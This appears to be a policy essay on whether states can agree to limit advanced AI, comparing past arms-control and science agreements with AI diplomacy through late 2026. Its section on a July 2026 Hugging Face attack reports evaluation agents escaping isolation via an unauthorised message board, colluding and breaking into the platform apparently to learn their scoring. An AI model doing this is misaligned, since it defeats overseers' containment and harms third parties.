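The violation went unnoticed for about six years, but the ozone layer kept recovering, which is why Bostrom thought imperfect enforcement might be enough in this case. Six years is a very long time in AI, however, and an AI project doesn't release an identifiable gas that drifts across borders.

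### Scientists who held back

Scientists have sometimes accepted limits without a treaty. In July 1974, they began a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which lasted only until the following February and led to the Asilomar rules. The US National Institutes of Health had some power to enforce its version of the rules because it could cut off funding to laboratories that broke them.

Competition still led to a violation. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the institutes hadn't yet approved. No one was hurt, and the researchers destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier. The public found out months later from the magazine *Science*.

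Many people could edit the genes of human embryos, because it takes only a fertility clinic and widely available laboratory tools. In November 2018, the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had done it, when a journalist found documents about his clinical trial and he announced that twins had already been born. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans and hadn't managed to stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

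Voluntary restraint recovered from both violations because they did limited harm, but it gave no protection against a determined government. While biologists were working out the Asilomar rules, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to use the same genetic techniques in weapons.

### Where advanced AI belongs

The table compares these cases with advanced AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human ability at most cognitive tasks. The ratings are rough judgements.

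| Case | Military value | Ease of checking | Who could do it | Harm from one breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Moderate | One state at first, others within years | Severe | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very high | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Dozens of states | Severe, but probably not global | Nine nuclear powers |
| American–Russian limits | Low for a few extra warheads | Good | Two states | Small | Lasted decades, lapsed in 2026 |
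| Biological weapons | Low for most states | Very poor | Dozens of states | Possibly global | Most complied, one huge breach |
| Ozone | Almost none | Good, but slow | Many factories | Small | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA and embryo editing | Low in the work scientists gave up | Poor | Many laboratories | Small so far | Mostly held |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Good for large data centers, poor for research | Perhaps five to ten companies, mostly in two countries | Possibly extinction | Undecided |

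AI rates high on military value because armed forces already use it and many leaders expect it to decide future wars. They may be wrong, but they will negotiate based on that belief. The ratings for checking compliance and for the number of developers reflect AI's dependence on huge data centers, and both will worsen if training keeps getting cheaper.

The last rating is the most disputed. If a forbidden AI would only give its owner an advantage, the NPT is a usable model, because a treaty that fails a few times would still be well worth having. But if such an AI could kill everyone, the agreement must never fail while it is in force. None of the cases combines very high military value with so little room for error. The Baruch Plan would have come closest, but states didn't adopt it.

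A temporary halt on AI would have an advantage over the NPT and the ban on biological weapons because it would not need to last indefinitely. Several agreements between rivals have lasted one or two decades.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

States tend to sign treaties on things they are willing to give up, which makes treaties look more powerful than they are. Suppose governments consider 100 possible bans, of which 40 are easy to keep and have a 90% chance of lasting, and 60 are hard to keep and have a 10% chance. If governments sign only the 40 easy ones, historians will find that about 90% of bans lasted, but the rate for all 100 would have been about 42%. If AI is one of the hard cases, the historians' figure would badly overstate the chance that an AI ban would last.

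Statistical studies can also understate a treaty's benefits. Governments may make the greatest effort where a problem is already bad, just as sick people are more likely to be in hospital, so a treaty's members could show poor results even though the treaty helped them. Surveys of treaties can miss restraint that happened without one. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying weapons against satellites without a formal agreement.

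History is also hard to use for judging existential risk because only survivors can study it. If 100 civilisations each relied on a treaty with a 50% chance of preventing extinction, about 50 would survive, and historians in each would look back on a treaty that never failed. They would see the same thing if the treaty were 99% reliable. Philosophers disagree about how much to adjust for this. The effect is weaker for nuclear war because most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the long peace between nuclear powers is some evidence that people managed the danger or got lucky. Near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis are useful because people survive to report them.

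Many of these cases come from nuclear history, but AI differs from nuclear weapons. The works Hatz reviewed point out that private companies lead AI development, that the same technology has uses throughout the economy, and that software is harder to track than uranium. Hatz replies that comparing very different things can still be useful, because it can show which methods won't carry over.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. But no instrument can yet examine an AI model and give a reading that experts on both sides would accept as proof of whether it is dangerous. This is a strong objection to treaties that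 limit what models can do, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles.

AI is also developing faster. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. Diplomats who expect superintelligence within a few years can't take that long. But governments can move quickly once they agree about a danger, as they did when they adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the ozone framework.

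Governments don't yet agree about AI, and Hatz's review contrasts this lack of agreement with the reaction to Hiroshima. Some people therefore expect that a serious AI accident would make a treaty possible. But Hiroshima is a discouraging precedent, because it convinced governments that nuclear weapons were both terrible and worth having, and the Baruch Plan failed the following year.

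## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Governments began serious diplomacy about advanced AI in November 2023, so we now have about three years of evidence on whether states will act in time. They have talked far more than most people expected in 2010, but none of their agreements limits how capable an AI system may be.

| Date | Agreement | Main promise | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
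| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, by 28 countries and the European Union | Cooperation on identifying the risks of advanced AI | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, by 16 companies | Each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk | No |
| November 2024 | US–China statement | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement, by about 60 countries | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
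| August 2025 | United Nations resolution | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | Creates both bodies, but gives states no duty to restrain AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | No |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks on risks and benefits, and contact about incidents | No inspections or penalties |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Safety measures at American AI companies | No |

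### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration, signed at a summit in England by countries including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned the useful scientific reports that Bengio leads, but it did not require any country to stop doing anything.

The sixteen companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit came closest to agreeing to a limit. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level that each company set for itself in advance. Each company also judged its own models, and nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Less than two years later, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its own commitment to pause. China's government didn't sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined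 the company commitments.

At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement that China accepted. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A year later, both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was easier to accept because it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

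Some binding rules exist. The European Union's AI Act applies in 27 countries and puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the amount of computation at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act does not limit how large a model they can train. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

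### Nuclear weapons and the United Nations

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders. Neither government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, so the promise required them to give up little. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an officer could formally make the decision while always following an AI's advice. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks more generally, but they held no second round under Biden.

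The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still help governments agree about the size of the danger, which matters a great deal if their incentives depend on it. The yearly dialogue gives smaller countries a place to speak, but it can't force the few countries that build the most advanced AI to do anything.

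### The Washington summit of September 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials who supported the talks argued that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to attend, but a government will probably reveal very little if it suspects the other side of coming to gather intelligence.

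The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026, for the date and delegations). China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent expected the two sides to use the next talks to look for common ground on major dangers such as runaway agents (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026).

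Xi then visited Washington for three days. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News reported that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

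The two governments described the deal in different terms:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Place in global governance | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The UN should have a central role |

The American position in the last row comes from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and the United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. The Chinese position comes from a foreign ministry spokesman two days after the summit, as reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The spokesman also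 said China was willing to keep talking directly to the United States.

The American name, "super intelligence dialogue", could mislead people because it sounds like a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence. If the two countries ever wanted to ban superintelligence in the usual sense, they would need to define the word carefully or use another one.

The difference over global governance is more serious. China could accept a stronger role for the UN without giving up much, since it could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce rules against it. The American government objects to international control itself. But that objection doesn't rule out a bilateral deal, because two countries can limit their own projects without creating a global regulator, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles.

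Neither the United States nor China has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each government would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A nuclear hotline mainly has to stop one government from misreading the other's actions. An AI channel might also require a government to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, which would be embarrassing and might reveal how advanced the system was.

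Even friendly governments can be slow to learn about incidents. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Washington and Beijing can't use a shared channel to warn each other about an incident if the company involved hasn't told its own government.

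### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

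Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Afterwards Trump told NBC News that they both thought some guardrails would be good, at least minimal ones. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026). The same day, he told the leaders of other Pacific countries that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

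Bessent was more definite, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent is the only source for the claim in the Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement.

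It is unclear whether officials also held the November round of the AI dialogue. Neither Reuters nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session, and on 24 November an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the round as scheduled for that month. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but there is no published agreement on testing or on what would trigger the incident channel.

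Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Common tests before release would improve on a hotline and give inspectors practice at examining models without learning how to copy them. But the tests would restrain developers only if a bad result blocked the release.

The United States is also restraining Chinese AI by limiting chip exports. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened those limits, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Export controls limit what China can build, but they are part of the race, and China hasn't agreed to them.

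The talks are also tied to trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trade gives both governments a reason to keep meeting, but a quarrel about tariffs could end the AI dialogue even if neither side objects to anything said in it.

### The White House Accord

Three days after the Washington summit ended, American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord isn't an agreement between states, but any international limit would require American companies to accept similar supervision.

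The government added deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

Auditors could make a later agreement easier by learning to check training runs and safety claims at home, because foreign inspectors could eventually use similar methods. But a company can meet both deadlines and still train the most capable model it can afford. The Accord also gives China no way to check what the auditors find.

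### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Coordination pessimists have often doubted that Chinese leaders take such risks seriously. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

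The essay shows that people in China can now discuss losing control of AI in one of the Party's most important publications, which is some evidence that Americans aren't the only ones worried about it. It doesn't show how large Xi thinks the risk is, or what he would give up to reduce it. Earlier the same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Those plans alone wouldn't stop Chinese companies from building more capable models.

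Any offer from China may be partly an attempt to slow the country that is ahead, but that doesn't make it worthless. States often sign arms treaties because the limits bind a rival, and the other side can test a state's sincerity by asking it to accept inspections.

### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

Some people expect governments to act only after AI causes a frightening accident. An event in July 2026 offers a partial test of this view. While OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn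 how the evaluation was scored.

This was close to what AI safety researchers had long warned about, since the agents worked together towards a goal that nobody had given them. Governments did a good deal in the following months:

- May: the United States and China agree to renew talks on AI safety.
- July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 20 September: American officials propose an alert system for AI incidents.
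- 24–26 September: Trump and Xi agree to set up an incident channel.
- 29 September: companies sign the White House Accord.
- 16 November: California sues OpenAI over the attack.
- 3 December: the White House announces deadlines under the Accord.

The US and China decided to hold talks two months before the attack, so it can't have caused that decision, but it may well have influenced what they talked about. Within about two months of the attack, Bessent raised both an alert system and a discussion of runaway agents, which are natural responses to such an attack. But a hotline is also a standard proposal between rivals, and officials needed something for their leaders to announce in September.

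The cause of the Accord is even harder to identify. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed a series of other incidents, most of them from May or June. Any of these might have mattered more to the White House than the Hugging Face incident did, or the White House might already have planned the Accord.

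California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Australia's plans for tighter rules followed the breach of its Medicare portal. Both governments were responding to a particular harm by a particular company. Companies may become more careful if courts make such accidents expensive, but a lawsuit in California does not restrain a laboratory in China.

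AI incidents seem to lead to measures aimed at the specific problem that occurred. After agents escape from a test, people ask for better isolation, faster warnings and someone to blame. A halt to AI development would guard against something that hasn't happened yet, so even a frightening accident may not persuade a government that it needs one. Fear can also intensify the AI race. Bessent cited the use of Chinese AI models in cyberattacks as a reason for American companies to stay ahead.

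The attack on Hugging Face was also mild compared with the disasters this debate is about. A worse incident might produce a stronger response. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963, but the two countries did not limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972.

### Do voters want limits?

Politicians might move faster if they thought voters would reward them. Polls from 2025 show wide support for restricting AI in the United States and Britain:

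| Pollster or sponsor | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October | 2,000 American adults | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever |
| Gallup, spring | About 3,100 American adults | 80% wanted rules for safety and data security even if they slow AI development |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January | 2,344 British adults | 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than people |

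The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign for limits, so they had a stake in the answers. Few people have thought much about superhuman AI, and they can support a hypothetical ban without giving up a product they use. Gallup did mention slower development in its question, which makes its result more convincing, but it asked about rules in general, not a halt.

Opinion elsewhere is less one-sided. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that in the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew didn't survey China, where public opinion has less direct influence on the government.

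All these polls were taken before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind, but they do show that many Americans and Britons were already open to strict limits. In those two countries, public opposition to limits is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the fact that few people vote on the issue, while AI companies and national security officials pay attention to it every day.

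### Talks as evidence about restraint

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, even though they were fighting over chips and tariffs at the time. This shows that rival governments are willing to discuss the subject. Officials who meet regularly can learn whom to call, what the other side fears and what wording it will accept, and they will need to know these things if they ever negotiate limits.

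But coordination pessimists mostly predicted that states wouldn't reach a *strong enough* agreement in time, and governments can meet many times without reaching one. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the record should move someone who began with a 10% chance that states would agree to a halt in time. Suppose talks like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if states were on course for a halt, and a 50% chance if they weren't. Learning of the talks raises the 10% to about 17%. Suppose also that the chance of having no binding limit by now was 70% if states were on course for a halt, and 98% if they weren't. The absence of a limit then lowers the estimate to about 12.5%.

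The final probability of a halt depends on how likely the talks were if no halt was coming. If that likelihood was only 20%, the final probability would be about 26%. If governments nearly always hold talks to look responsible, it would be below 10%, because the talks would be almost no evidence for a halt and the lack of a limit would still be evidence against one.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreed definition of an incident, or a date for exchanging test results, would show that the dialogue is moving beyond a promise to talk. Evidence of restraint would require a greater sacrifice, such as one government offering to cap its largest training runs if the other did the same and let inspectors check.
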